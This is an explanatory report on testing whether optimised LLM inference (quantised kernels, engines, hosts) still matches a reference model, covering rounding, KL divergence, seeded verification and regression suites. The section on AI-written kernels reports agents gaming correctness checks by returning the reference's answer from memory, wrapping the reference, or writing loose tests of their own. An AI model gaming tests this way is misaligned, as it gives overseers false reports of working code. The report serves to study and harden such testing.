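The kernel for an INT8 layer first multiplies pairs of integers and adds up the products in a 32-bit integer. It then multiplies the total by one scale for the activations and one for the weights, and rounds the result to bfloat16. For example, activations of 90 and 40 and weights of 110 and −25 give a total of 9,900 − 1,000 = 8,900. With scales of 0.02 and 0.003, the result is 0.534, which rounds to about 0.535 in bfloat16.

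The first stage involves no rounding. In the models that Chen used, no product can exceed 16,256, so a 32-bit integer can hold the sum of 132,104 products, and the longest sum in any layer had 12,288 products. Every correct kernel therefore gets the same total, whatever order it adds in, and any disagreement between correct kernels must come from the second stage. One kernel may compute (8,900 × 0.02) × 0.003 and another 8,900 × (0.02 × 0.003). FP32 rounds the intermediate results differently, so when the exact answer lies almost halfway between two bfloat16 numbers, the kernels can return different ones.

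vLLM has two INT8 kernels for this job, one based on NVIDIA's CUTLASS library and one written in Triton, and it picks one according to the hardware. Chen (2026), in *The Integer Alibi*, swapped one for the other and kept the model, the prompts, the GPU and the engine the same. With Qwen3-1.7B and greedy decoding, each kernel reproduced its own output exactly after a restart. But the two kernels did not produce the same text for any of 8 prompts, or for any of 64 prompts in a longer run. Qwen3-8B gave the same result on 16 prompts.

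The numerical differences that caused this were tiny. Chen recorded the inputs of every linear layer, 196 in the smaller model and 252 in the larger, and fed them to both kernels. Only 18 of the 448 layers gave identical outputs. In the others, about five output values in a million differed, and none by more than one bfloat16 spacing.

Chen then had both versions of the smaller model predict the next token at 16,384 positions in the same texts, so that one changed token could not affect later predictions. The most probable token differed between the versions at 4.7 per cent of positions. It differed at 34 per cent of the tenth of positions where the top two logits were closest. It never differed where they were more than about 9 apart.

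The 4.7 per cent disagreement between the kernels is smaller than the 8.6 per cent Chen found when comparing the same kernel's output for a text processed in one pass and generated token by token. An engine does both for every request, so swapping the kernel changed the output less than the engine's normal operation does. Chen didn't test the quality of the text and doesn't claim that either kernel makes it worse. The result supports the engineers' view that requiring identical bits is too strict, but a reader could not tell from the two replies that only a few numbers per million had changed.

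The right tolerance also depends on the number format. Chen made the same kind of comparison for FP8, where the running total is a floating-point number and each addition can be rounded. With sums of 512 terms, two FP8 kernels differed on 8 per cent of outputs. With 32,768 terms, they differed on 53 per cent, and a third of those differences were two spacings or more. The INT8 kernels differed on a few outputs per million at every length. A tolerance of one spacing is therefore reasonable for INT8, but it would reject sound FP8 kernels on long sums.

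### Faults that fit inside the tolerance

Chen drew up seven checks from this work for deciding whether two INT8 kernels are interchangeable. They test whether the kernels received the same inputs, whether the sums could overflow, whether the sums are small enough for FP32 to hold exactly, and whether both kernels computed the same sums. The outputs must be equal when every scale is a power of two, and may differ by at most one spacing otherwise. The last check uses the gap between the leading logits to estimate the risk of a changed token. CUTLASS and Triton passed, but nobody had tried the checks on a kernel known to be faulty.

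Chen (2026), in *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels*, built a reference version of the INT8 layer with exact sums and introduced nine families of faults, including a control that changes nothing. Five are mistakes in the scaling and rounding stage, two make the integer sums too large, and one gives the two kernels different inputs. Most of the faults came in three sizes, affecting one number, 1 per cent of the numbers or all of them. Chen injected them into the 196 layers of Qwen3-1.7B, with both ordinary and power-of-two scales, for a total of 8,232 combinations, or cells.

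| Fault | Cells | Cells in which an output changed | Cells in which a check caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scales rounded to bfloat16 before use | 1,176 | 439 | 0 |
| Extra rounding between the two multiplications | 1,176 | 448 | 0 |
| Scales multiplied together first | 1,176 | 205 | 0 |
| Output cut off instead of rounded, ordinary scales | 588 | 478 | 0 |
| Output cut off instead of rounded, power-of-two scales | 588 | 494 | 494 |
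| Sum overflows 32 bits | 392 | 392 | 392 |
| Sum too large for FP32 to hold exactly | 392 | 392 | 392 |
| Kernels receive different inputs | 1,176 | 984 | 1,176 |
| No fault (control) | 392 | 0 | 0 |

Every check also missed the fifth rounding-stage fault in all 1,176 of its cells. This fault applies a scale inside the sum, which turns the integer sum into a floating-point one. The checks therefore missed four of the five rounding-stage faults in every cell, even when the faults affected every output. They did well on everything else and raised no false alarms on the control.

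A mistake in one rounding step moves a result at most to the neighbouring bfloat16 number. In all 5,880 cells with a rounding-stage fault, the largest difference was zero or one spacing. Correct kernels also differ by one spacing, so no threshold can separate the two groups, because a limit of zero would reject CUTLASS or Triton and a limit of one accepts the faults. By contrast, when the kernels received different inputs, the outputs usually moved by 68 to 35,571 spacings. Chen withdrew an earlier claim that the checks could decide whether two kernels are interchangeable.

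The experiment shows that such faults can go undetected. It doesn't show how common they are, because Chen chose them, or whether they matter, because Chen measured the outputs of single layers and not the quality of text. One of the faults, cutting off digits, would probably matter if it affected every output. It always moves a number towards zero, by half the gap between representable numbers on average, so the errors don't cancel as ordinary rounding errors do.

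Chen's tolerance check used only the largest difference. A tester who also counted the differing outputs and averaged the signed differences would easily catch a kernel that truncates its results instead of rounding them. About half of all results lie closer to the representable number above than to the one below, so truncating changes about half of the outputs, whereas the two correct kernels differed on five in a million. Counting would not reveal a fault that affects a single number.

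### Scales that make equality possible

Chen's own solution is to make every scale a power of two, such as 0.125, which removes the reason for the tolerance. Multiplying by a power of two changes a number's exponent but not its digits, so the order of the multiplications no longer matters (except for numbers too large or too small for the format), and two correct kernels must return the same bits.

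Chen had tried this as a diagnostic in the first study, replacing every weight scale with the nearest power of two. The two kernels then agreed on every prompt, but the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts a given text, rose by 157 per cent. Chen therefore did not recommend the method for live use.

The second study traced 99.8 per cent of that damage to a mistake. Chen had changed the scales without recalculating the stored weights. For example, a weight of 3.7 with a scale of 0.1 is stored as 37. Rounding the scale to the nearest power of two gives 0.125, and 37 × 0.125 is 4.625, which is 25 per cent too large. The right procedure divides the original weight by the new scale. That gives 29.6, which the computer stores as 30 and reads back as 3.75.

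To check that nothing else had changed, Chen first rebuilt the existing quantised model with the old scales until it matched the published file byte for byte. In the first attempt, 6.4 per cent of the weights differed because the original software divided in bfloat16 and Chen's used FP32. The corrected procedure gave the following results.

| Model | Layers identical, ordinary scales | Layers identical, power-of-two scales | Prompts identical, ordinary scales | Prompts identical, power-of-two scales | Change in perplexity |
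|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8 of 196 | 196 of 196 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | +0.32% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10 of 252 | 252 of 252 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | −0.28% |
| Qwen3-14B | not measured | not measured | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | +0.48% |

The changes for the two smaller models are within measurement noise. For the 14B model, the 90 per cent interval excludes zero and extends to +0.76 per cent, so there is probably a small real degradation. On the 1.7B model, the only one Chen timed, prompt processing ranged from 9.6 per cent slower to 1.4 per cent faster across six settings on a shared machine.

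With these scales, the equality check caught the cut-off fault in every cell where it changed an output. Two of the other faults, rounding the scales to bfloat16 and rounding between the multiplications, have no effect here because bfloat16 holds a power of two exactly. A kernel with one of these faults would pass the equality check and work properly on such a model, but the fault would affect outputs again if someone later used the kernel with ordinary scales.

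The method makes two kernels agree, but the engines that use them can still produce different outputs. With power-of-two scales, SGLang matched vLLM on only one of eight prompts in the first study, because the engines also differ in attention and other operations that use floating-point sums. Chen tested one pair of kernels on one type of GPU, with models from one family.

### Kernels that an AI wrote to pass the test

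AI agents now write kernels, including some for production engines such as SGLang, but they don't yet do this work reliably. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's coding agents complete an estimated 25 per cent of tasks that involve writing inference and serving code, compared with 79 per cent of those that involve monitoring training runs. The 25 per cent figure doesn't measure how many of the failures produce a kernel that runs and returns wrong numbers, but a company that uses agents for this work depends heavily on testing the kernels afterwards.

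In the usual method, an agent writes hundreds of versions of a kernel, a program discards those that fail the tolerance test, and the agent builds on the fastest of the rest. METR's agent made up to 300 attempts at each task. A kernel that skips the computation is faster than one that does it, so if the test has a gap that lets such a kernel pass, the search tends to find it.

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI said its agent had written kernels up to 100 times faster than PyTorch's. Outside users found that some of them were slower. Sakana AI acknowledged that its system had exploited the way the evaluation code handled memory, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

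METR came across the same trick that month. One of its kernels was far too fast, and METR believes it computed nothing. The kernel allocated memory for its output, received the block that had just held the reference's answer, and returned it unchanged, so the test compared the correct answer with itself. No tolerance can catch this, because the difference is exactly zero.

METR removed that result after reading the kernels by hand, but it missed another invalid kernel and published it as a valid solution. Nagaitsev and colleagues later found that this kernel, METR's fastest for one of the DeepSeek-V3 attention tasks, left out the rotary position step, so the model would have lost its information about word order.

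Martínez and Sorensen saw agents avoid the work more directly. Some wrote a wrapper that called the PyTorch reference and returned its output. Others wrote their own test with tolerances loose enough for their kernel to pass. Martínez and Sorensen had to forbid both in writing and require every agent to use KernelBench's original test.

Developers have responded by making the tests harder to cheat. Martínez and Sorensen list several such measures:

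- running the new kernel before the reference, so that no correct answer is left in memory
- comparing outputs on 1,000 random inputs
- waiting for all GPU work to finish before stopping the clock
- rechecking any kernel with a suspiciously large speed-up.

Checking whether a kernel runs faster than the chip allows is easy and effective. In both METR's case and Wafer's, the first sign of trouble was an impossible speed. A tester can divide the number of multiplications a kernel needs by the chip's peak rate to get a minimum time, and reject any kernel that finishes sooner, unless it uses a method that needs fewer multiplications.

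Martínez and Sorensen doubt that better tests will be enough. A kernel could compute softmax correctly except when its input contains one hidden value, which random inputs would almost never include. They want AI-written kernels to come with proofs, and they used AI agents to produce proved kernels for all 100 tasks in KernelBench's first level. For 14 simple operations, the proofs guarantee the exact floating-point result. The proofs for the other 86 treat numbers as exact, as Volta does.

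Those 86 proofs do not bound rounding error. The textbook matrix–vector kernel, which differed from PyTorch's result by 53.5, and the Kahan version, which differed by 0.03, both satisfy the same specification. Martínez and Sorensen therefore also ran every proved kernel through KernelBench's tolerance test, which led them to replace the textbook sum.

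## Comparing next-token probabilities

Chen's correct and faulty kernels both changed a layer's outputs by one spacing, so a test on one layer could not tell them apart. Some testers therefore compare the next-token probabilities that the model computes from its final logits. If two versions gave the same probabilities after every text, no user could tell which one had replied. On this view, the right way to test an optimised version is to measure how far its probabilities are from the reference's.

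Comparing next-token probabilities gives far more information per prompt than a benchmark does. A mathematics problem gives one right-or-wrong result, often after thousands of tokens of reasoning, whereas a recorded answer of 1,000 tokens gives 1,000 positions at which to compare the probabilities that both versions assign to every token in the vocabulary. In *QDA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent designs a quantised version of a given model by trying many candidates. Measuring one candidate's benchmark accuracy took 23 to 86 GPU-hours, while comparing its probabilities with the original model's took minutes and used between 1/350 and 1/990 as much compute.

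Benchmark scores are also noisy. *G²PTQ* (2026) argues that 4-bit quantisation often lowers them too little to reveal a real change in the model. Errors in single layers are a poor substitute, because they can build up or cancel before they reach the output. Li and colleagues tested both layer-by-layer error and the difference in output probabilities on 44 pairs of quantised models. Layer-by-layer error ranked the two models in the same order as accuracy did in 73 per cent of pairs, and the difference in output probabilities did so in 82 per cent.

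### Perplexity and KL divergence

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a given text. If q(xₜ) is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually appears at position t, then over N positions

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σₜ ln q(xₜ))

A model that always gave the actual next token a probability of 0.5 would have a perplexity of 2. Perplexity does not depend on how the model divides the remaining probability among the other tokens.

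KL divergence compares the whole distributions. With p for the reference, q for the optimised version and v running over the vocabulary, its average over the text is

KL = (1/N) Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) ln(pₜ(v) / qₜ(v))

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two versions' next-token probabilities is zero only if the probabilities are identical. It grows fastest when the optimised version gives very little probability to a token that is likely under the reference version.

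Take a vocabulary of two tokens and a text of two positions. The reference gives each token 0.5 both times.

| Position | Optimised version, token in the text | Optimised version, other token | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.032 |

The probabilities of the tokens in the text multiply to 0.25 for both versions (0.5 × 0.5 and 0.4 × 0.625), so both have a perplexity of 2. The optimised version predicts the first token worse and the second one better, and the two changes cancel. KL divergence is never negative, so the differences at the two positions can't cancel, and the mean is 0.026.

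### Recording the logits and comparing them

The tester runs the reference version over a fixed text and saves its logits at every position, then runs the optimised version over the same text. Both versions read the same tokens throughout, as in Chen's test of next-token predictions, so an early difference in predictions can't affect later positions.

llama.cpp includes a tool for this. According to llama.cpp's *Perplexity* documentation, contributors normally use the test portion of WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. The first run saves the FP16 model's logits, which take up 37 GiB for Llama 3. The second run loads them, runs the quantised model and prints the mean KL divergence, the share of positions where both versions rank the same token first, and the spread of changes in the probability of the token that actually comes next. The documentation gives these results for Llama 3 8B,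 a model from 2024.

| Bits (llama.cpp format) | Change in perplexity | Mean KL | Same top token | Worst 1 in 1,000 positions lose at least | Best 1 in 1,000 gain at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (q8_0) | +0.04% | 0.0014 | 97.7% | 6.6 points | 6.4 points |
| 6 (q6_K) | +0.35% | 0.0055 | 96.0% | 16.6 points | 13.6 points |
| 4 (q4_K_M) | +2.8% | 0.031 | 91.9% | 56.1 points | 27.1 points |
| 2 (q2_K) | +56% | 0.45 | 71.1% | 98.9 points | 50.0 points |

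The last two columns help to separate noise from damage. If the largest gains and losses are about equal, as they are at 8 bits, quantisation has mostly added noise. At 4 bits, the losses are twice as large as the gains, so the model has become worse at predicting the text. The effect of a 4-bit format also depends on the model. Llama 2 7B in the same format had a mean KL divergence of 0.013, less than half that of Llama 3 8B.

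KL divergence also detects much smaller changes than perplexity. The 8-bit version raised perplexity by 0.0027, with an uncertainty of 0.0010, which is barely distinguishable from zero. The KL divergence of the 8-bit version was more than 200 times its uncertainty. However, part of that KL divergence comes from the tool, which rounds the stored logits to 16-bit integers to save space. When llama.cpp's developers compared the FP16 model with its own stored logits, they got a KL divergence of 0.00055, about 40 per cent of the 8-bit result. Testers should run this null comparison before interpreting small values.

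Li and colleagues instead save space by keeping the reference's 128 most probable tokens at each position and merging all the others into one entry. This shrinks a record of up to 0.56 terabytes to about one gigabyte. Merging tokens can only lower the KL divergence, and it did so by at most 0.4 per cent on nine models that they scored both ways.

Comparing next-token probabilities is now routine for low-bit releases. In *Displacement Is Not Direction*, Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026) count hundreds of quantised files that volunteers and companies have published for one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Running a full set of benchmarks on each file would be impractical, so people measure its KL divergence from the bfloat16 original or compare the two perplexities. *Shifter Quantization* (2026), which proposes a new number format, follows llama.cpp's procedure on 147,900 predictions and uses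 KL divergence as its main measure of quality.

The result of the comparison depends on which program runs the optimised version. Li and colleagues compute the probabilities inside vLLM, with the same kernels that will later serve users. One of those kernels stores its scales in FP8, but the quantisation software had chosen the weights assuming bfloat16 scales. A comparison in any other program would not have shown the resulting error.

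Even in the right engine, the usual procedure can miss faults. An engine that reads a finished text in one pass uses its prefill path, so errors in the kernels that decode one token at a time may not show up. Feeding in the recorded text token by token tests those kernels but is slower. The passages can also be too short. *Shifter Quantization* scores only 255 predictions in each passage, and the 8-bit attention kernel that failed to find a fact in 128,000 tokens of text could easily pass such a test.

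Non-finite logits need separate treatment because distances from them are undefined. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, ran an FP8 kernel twelve times, got non-finite logits in ten of the runs and had to leave those runs out of the analysis. Dropping such runs from an average without reporting them would hide the most serious fault. Saved reference logits can be faulty too. JohannesGaessler published reference logits for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct, then deleted them because unstable hardware might have corrupted them.

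### "Statistically lossless" quantisation

Few people have any feeling for whether a KL divergence of 0.03 is large. Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026), in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, propose a measure that reads as a percentage, the expected acceptance rate:

EAR = (1/N) Σₜ Σᵥ min(pₜ(v), qₜ(v))

In the two-token example, the overlap is 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 at the first position and 0.5 + 0.375 = 0.875 at the second, so the rate is 88.75 per cent. The name comes from speculative decoding, in which the reference would accept this share of the tokens drafted by the optimised version. It is also the largest share of positions at which the two versions could pick the same token, however their random draws are coordinated.

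Helcig and colleagues use the measure to distinguish two meanings of "lossless". A quantised model is task-lossless if its benchmark scores stay within the original's own run-to-run variation, in practice at least 99 per cent of the average score. It is distribution-lossless if its next-token probabilities are practically indistinguishable from the original's, which they define as an acceptance rate of about 0.99. Their method gives each layer its own number of bits per weight, from 2 to 8, and searches for the smallest average that meets the chosen target. On four models, this average was 3.3 to 4.7 bits for the task target and 5.0 to 6.6 for the distribution target.

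A model can therefore keep its benchmark scores while its probabilities shift noticeably. Two strong 4-bit methods, QTIP and YAQA, kept more than 99 per cent of Llama-3.3-70B's benchmark performance but had acceptance rates of only 0.954 and 0.962. The shift can raise costs by making the model write more tokens. On school mathematics problems, the task-lossless version of Qwen3-8B wrote 2.2 per cent more reasoning tokens than the original and the ordinary 4-bit version wrote 2.9 per cent more, while the distribution-lossless version wrote no more than the original.

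The position of the quantisation grid affects how many bits per weight the stricter target requires. If a group of weights runs from −0.8 to 1.2, a grid centred on zero has to cover −1.2 to 1.2. Its steps are 1.2 times as wide as those of a grid fitted to the weights, so the variance of its rounding error is 1.2², or 1.44, times as large. On Llama-3.1-8B, grids centred on zero needed 7.0 bits per weight to reach an acceptance rate of 0.99, and fitted grids needed 5.5.

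The acceptance rate also indicates roughly how often the most probable token changes. One minus this rate is the total variation, the share of probability that has moved. In Felicio's measurements on 802 compressed or deliberately disturbed copies of 19 open models, the share of positions where the most probable token changed was typically 1.05 times the total variation, and between 0.89 and 1.29 times in 95 per cent of cases. An acceptance rate of 0.96 thus means that roughly 4 per cent of greedy choices change, whatever the model or text.

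The same mean KL divergence can correspond to different acceptance rates, because KL divergence grows with the square of a small change, so a few large changes dominate its average. Suppose the reference again gives two tokens 0.5 each. If the optimised version moves 0.1 of the probability from one token to the other at every position, the mean KL divergence is 0.020 and the acceptance rate is 0.9. If it moves 0.4 at only one position in 25, the mean KL divergence is still 0.020, but the acceptance rate is 0.984.

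Felicio compared pairs of versions tested on different models and texts. The version with the lower KL divergence had more changed tokens in 10.8 per cent of cases, and the version with the lower total variation did in 1.3 per cent. When both versions came from the same model and were tested on the same text, the figure for KL divergence was only 0.2 per cent. A tester comparing two versions side by side can use either measure, but KL figures from different reports aren't safely comparable.

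The threshold of 0.99 is harder to defend. When Chen swapped one correct INT8 kernel for another, the most probable token changed at 4.7 per cent of positions, though exact ties between bfloat16 logits may have inflated that figure. If Felicio's ratio holds for rounding noise, the acceptance rate between the two kernels was about 0.955, and applying the threshold strictly would reject a harmless swap. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) separately criticises Helcig and colleagues for not calculating how large an evaluation has to be to support a claim of losslessness.

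### When only the text is available

A customer of a hosted model usually can't see its logits, but can still test whether the host's replies and those of a trusted copy come from the same distribution. Gao, Liang and Guestrin introduced this approach in 2024 as "model equality testing", and *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) summarises it. The method is a two-sample test, which estimates how likely two sets of samples are to have a common source.

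The test scores the similarity of two replies, for example by counting the positions at which their tokens match. It then compares the average similarity within each set with the average similarity between the sets. For example, suppose each reply is one token, the trusted copy answers "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, and the host answers "yes" 80 per cent of the time and "no" otherwise. Two random replies from the trusted copy match with probability 0.5, two from the host with probability 0.68, and one from each with probability 0.5. The test statistic is 0.5 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18. It would be zero, apart from chance, if both answered alike. To see how often chance alone would produce a statistic this large, the tester can pool all the replies, split them at random into two sets many times, and recompute the statistic for each split.

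Such tests work on any host, but they need many samples because many replies are plausible under either distribution. Karvonen and colleagues describe a related method that draws 100 reference replies per prompt and still fails to reliably distinguish 8-bit models from the originals.

DiFR removes most of this randomness by fixing the seed. Like SGLang's repeatable mode, vLLM multiplies seeded noise by the temperature, adds it to each token's logit, and picks the token with the largest total. A verifier who knows the seed and has the model's weights can recompute these totals and see which token the host should have chosen. More than 98 per cent of tokens match between correct runs.

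The score is the gap between the verifier's highest total and the total of the token the host returned. Suppose that after "The capital of France is" the verifier's totals are 20.2 for "Paris", 20.1 for "Lyon" and 15.2 for "London". If the host returned "Paris", the score is 0. "Lyon" scores 0.1, which rounding could explain, and "London" scores 5.0, which it could not. Karvonen and colleagues cap very large scores, average the scores over a batch of tokens and compare the result with scores from runs known to be correct. The verifier processes each finished reply in a single prefill pass, so checking takes much less computing time than generating.

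They tested three models in vLLM with several deliberate faults. The table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three. Each figure is the probability that a random batch from the faulty version scores higher than a random batch from a correct one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Fault | 300 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
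| 8-bit KV cache | 0.922 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.556 | 0.702 | 0.769 |

The test therefore detects 4-bit weights within 300 tokens, about the length of one ordinary reply. If an operator limits false alarms to at most 1 per cent of correct batches, the figure for 4-bit weights falls to 0.977 at 300 tokens and returns to 1.000 at 1,000 tokens.

Karvonen and colleagues also simulated a sampler bug that, on 1 per cent of tokens, ignored the probabilities and picked at random among the top 2 or the top 32 tokens. On Llama 3.1 8B, the averaged score detected both forms with modest batches. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it missed the top-2 form because ordinary differences between GPU types outweighed the effect of the few bad tokens. Setting all but the most extreme scores to zero before averaging let the test separate faulty from correct batches perfectly at 10,000 tokens.

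Perplexity checks are easier to evade. A dishonest host could serve a 4-bit model and lower the temperature until the average log-probability of its tokens matched the original model's. In Karvonen and colleagues' simulation of this attack, a test based on that average did little better than chance, while DiFR still detected the substitution.

The method requires the model's weights, knowledge of the host's sampling code and a shared seed, and nobody has yet evaluated it on speculative decoding. At temperature zero there is no noise, so anyone with the weights can already run the check. Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to each of five public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B. One scored close to their bfloat16 reference and another close to an FP8 version, matching the precision each host advertised. The other three differed more, and two of those were using an older chat template with a different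 system prompt. A high score therefore shows that the host's setup differs from the reference, which may be a mistake or deliberate.

The verifier also has to decide which differences to accept as normal. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the Transformers library differed from vLLM about as much as an 8-bit KV cache did. Karvonen and colleagues left Transformers out of their set of correct runs for the main results, but another tester could reasonably have included it, which would have made the test less sensitive.

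### A different distribution may not be a worse one

These measures give the size of a change but not whether it makes the model's answers better or worse. Felicio compared two methods of pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero, on Gemma-3-4B. On school mathematics problems, both produced a KL divergence of 0.10 from the original model and changed the most probable token about equally often, but one lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8.

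Nikolić and colleagues compared KL divergence with benchmark scores for 69 quantised versions of two models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Devstral-Small-2-24B. Across all versions of a model, those with higher KL divergence tended to score lower, with rank correlations of −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral (−1 would be a perfect inverse ordering). Most of that relationship came from badly damaged versions. Among the 17 Qwen versions closest to the original, the correlation was 0.00, and among the 16 closest Devstral versions it was −0.24, which could easily be chance. Thirteen variants of the measurement, including perplexity and longer passages, did no better.

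Their explanation is that a score depends on how many answers change and on how many of the changes are improvements. Suppose the original gets 700 of 1,000 questions right, and two faster versions each change 80 answers. The version that loses 40 correct answers and gains 40 still scores 700, while the one that loses 70 and gains 10 scores 640. Among the Qwen versions closest to the original, KL divergence correlated strongly (0.94) with the number of changed answers, but it was a poor predictor of whether they changed for better or worse.

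The finding deserves some caution because Nikolić and colleagues work at ByteShape, which publishes quantised models, and in one of their tests a ByteShape model with a higher KL divergence did slightly better than its rivals. The groups are also small, and the versions in them have nearly equal scores, so benchmark noise would make them hard to rank even with a perfect measure of quality. Still, the data support the researchers' advice to use KL divergence to weed out damaged versions, but not to prefer one good version to another because its value is slightly lower.

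A defender of the standard can also reply that a speed-up is supposed to leave the model unchanged. A host that promises a particular model should deliver that model. A change that leaves one score intact can also do harm elsewhere, as when unmasked padding made Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests. On this argument, a tester who finds a large shift should look for its cause even if benchmark scores haven't changed.

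### Repetition and rare failures

Perplexity can be misleadingly low for bad text when the tester computes it on a model's own output. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, reports that repetitive, degenerate output can have a lower perplexity than the good text it replaced. A model that is repeating itself may give each further token a probability of 0.99, for a perplexity of 1.01, whereas good prose is less predictable and has a higher perplexity.

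Scoring both versions on the same fixed text avoids this problem, but it can't reveal loops because the optimised version doesn't generate any text. Li and colleagues' agent changed the texts used to set up the 4-bit quantisation of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the KL divergence fell by 30 per cent. But when the agent had this version write full answers to hard problems, 12 of 191 hit the length limit, compared with 3 for the original model. Most of the 12 were programming answers stuck in a cycle of debugging.

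Averages also hide severe but rare failures. The 4-bit version of Llama 3 8B had only 2.8 per cent higher perplexity, but at one position in 1,000 the probability of the correct token fell by at least 56 percentage points. A rarer fault that produced a KL divergence of 10 at one position in 10,000 would add 0.001 to the mean, which is less than the mean KL divergence measured for the 8-bit version, and would lower the acceptance rate by at most 0.0001.

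The comparison should cover the worst positions as well as the mean, with results reported separately by language, subject and context length. The largest drops in probability should be shown with the surrounding text, because a person has to judge whether they matter. Kaplan points out that a measure of token agreement counts a wrong space the same as a wrong digit, and the model's certainty about a token doesn't predict how much harm changing it will do.

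Li and colleagues use the KL divergence to discard most candidates with little compute, then have the few promising ones write long answers and count the answers that are wrong, loop or stop at the length limit. After finding the 12 unfinished answers, the agent kept the new set-up texts but also adjusted the quantisation scales using 1,200 long answers that the quantised model had written. The final version scored 1.3 percentage points higher on the benchmarks than the best published recipe.

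## Comparing results on tasks

Testers who compare results on tasks judge an optimised version by what users get from it. The version passes if its answers are right, and its programs run, as often as the reference's. Li and colleagues' agent lowered the KL divergence of a 4-bit model, but the model left several hard problems unfinished. A user who had asked one of those questions would care about the missing answer, not the divergence.

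Comparing probabilities can't show which changed tokens matter, and some can matter much more than others. In earlier work on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Kaplan replaced single tokens in the model's replies with plausible alternatives. The model had assigned similar probabilities to its original digits and punctuation, 0.999 and 0.989, but changing a digit altered an AI judge's verdict on the reply in 23.3 per cent of cases, compared with 3.3 per cent for a punctuation mark.

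Comparing results also doesn't require logits, so it works across different chips, engines and hosts. AWS's *Dataset Evaluation Design* calls benchmark scores the "coarsest, cheapest signal" and examines individual prompts and modules only after a score has failed. Li and colleagues, however, found benchmarks far more expensive than comparing probabilities. The cost depends on the benchmark, because a short school problem takes a few hundred tokens to answer, while a competition problem may take many thousands.

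### What a regression suite contains

A regression suite is a fixed set of tasks that developers rerun after every change. vLLM's developers built one after version 0.20.0 passed the project's automated tests in May 2026 but needed two emergency patches within days (Luu, 2026, *Keeping vLLM Production Quality*). One fault broke OpenAI's gpt-oss on Blackwell chips when an operator split the model across several GPUs. The other slowed down DeepSeek V4. No test had run those models from start to finish on that hardware.

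The suite now runs every night and on every release candidate. It includes GSM8K (1,319 school mathematics problems), GPQA (graduate-level science questions), the AIME competition problems and a test of tool calls. A good suite needs several kinds of task because each kind exposes different faults.

Short questions take little compute, so a tester can ask many of them, and they quickly reveal gross errors such as a wrong rotation in the attention kernel. Sending hundreds at once, with prompts of unequal length, also tests batching and padding.

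Tasks that require long reasoning exercise the decode kernels and the KV cache. In the DeepSeek-R1 test from MLCommons, an industry consortium, replies average 3,880 tokens and can't exceed 20,000. A slightly damaged model has thousands of chances to make a mistake or fall into a loop, and an answer that reaches the limit unfinished counts as a failure.

Programming tasks are useful because a computer can check the answers and one wrong character can make a program fail. Kaplan's checker takes the longest block of code from a reply, deletes any tests the model wrote, and runs hidden tests in a separate process with a time limit.

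Long contexts need their own tests. The 8-bit attention kernel usually missed a fact hidden in a text of 128,000 tokens, while prompts in the DeepSeek-R1 test average 800 tokens. Luu's list of nightly tests includes no long-context benchmark.

In a tool call, the model writes a request that another program has to parse, with the right function name and arguments. A misplaced bracket can make the request useless even if a person would understand it. vLLM's nightly suite and OpenVINO's *Testing LLM and VLM serving accuracy*, which documents Intel's inference software, both use the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard to test tool calls.

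A suite should also cover several languages. Marchisio and colleagues found in 2024, according to Kaplan, that quantisation does most harm in languages that don't use the Latin alphabet, and that automatic scores understate the harm that human readers notice. Borgersen and Goodwin found no significant difference between languages in 2025, but they used only automatic scores and a 70-billion-parameter model, which tolerates low precision better than a small one.

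None of these tasks would have revealed the drop in refusals that Himelstein and colleagues measured when they left padding unmasked, so a test suite should also include some harmful requests.

Even a good suite tests only the configurations that developers run it on. vLLM's nightly suite covers 17 combinations of model and chip, but the engine supports more than 1,000 model architectures and 600 types of accelerator.

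### How far a score may fall

The pass marks in vLLM's automated tests are generous. One test runs benchmarks through lm-eval, a widely used program for scoring language models, and by default accepts any score of at least 92 per cent of a stored baseline. A contributor, yongzhe2160cs (2026), in *[CI] Add opt-in statistically-calibrated lm-eval accuracy gate (Wilson lower bound)*, calculates that with a baseline of 75.5 per cent, and so a pass mark of 69.5, a model with a real loss of 3 to 5 points would usually pass a test of 1,000 questions. The standard error of the score is about 1.4 points, so the pass mark is more than four standard errors below the baseline. The contributor's proposed rule, which takes the number of questions into account, was still a draft in June 2026.

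Another vLLM test expected Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter model, to score 93 per cent on GSM8K and failed if the score was below 85. It began failing in March 2026. SandishKumarHN (2026), in *Lower Nemotron-3-Super-120B-A12B-BF16 GSM8K accuracy threshold*, proposed lowering the expected score to 91, believing that the model was scoring 91 or 92. Another developer answered that a score of 91 would have passed anyway and that the logged score was 74.2. SandishKumarHN then found an indexing error in the speculative decoding code and withdrew the proposal. The test caught this error because it lowered the score by 19 points, but would have missed one that lowered it by seven.

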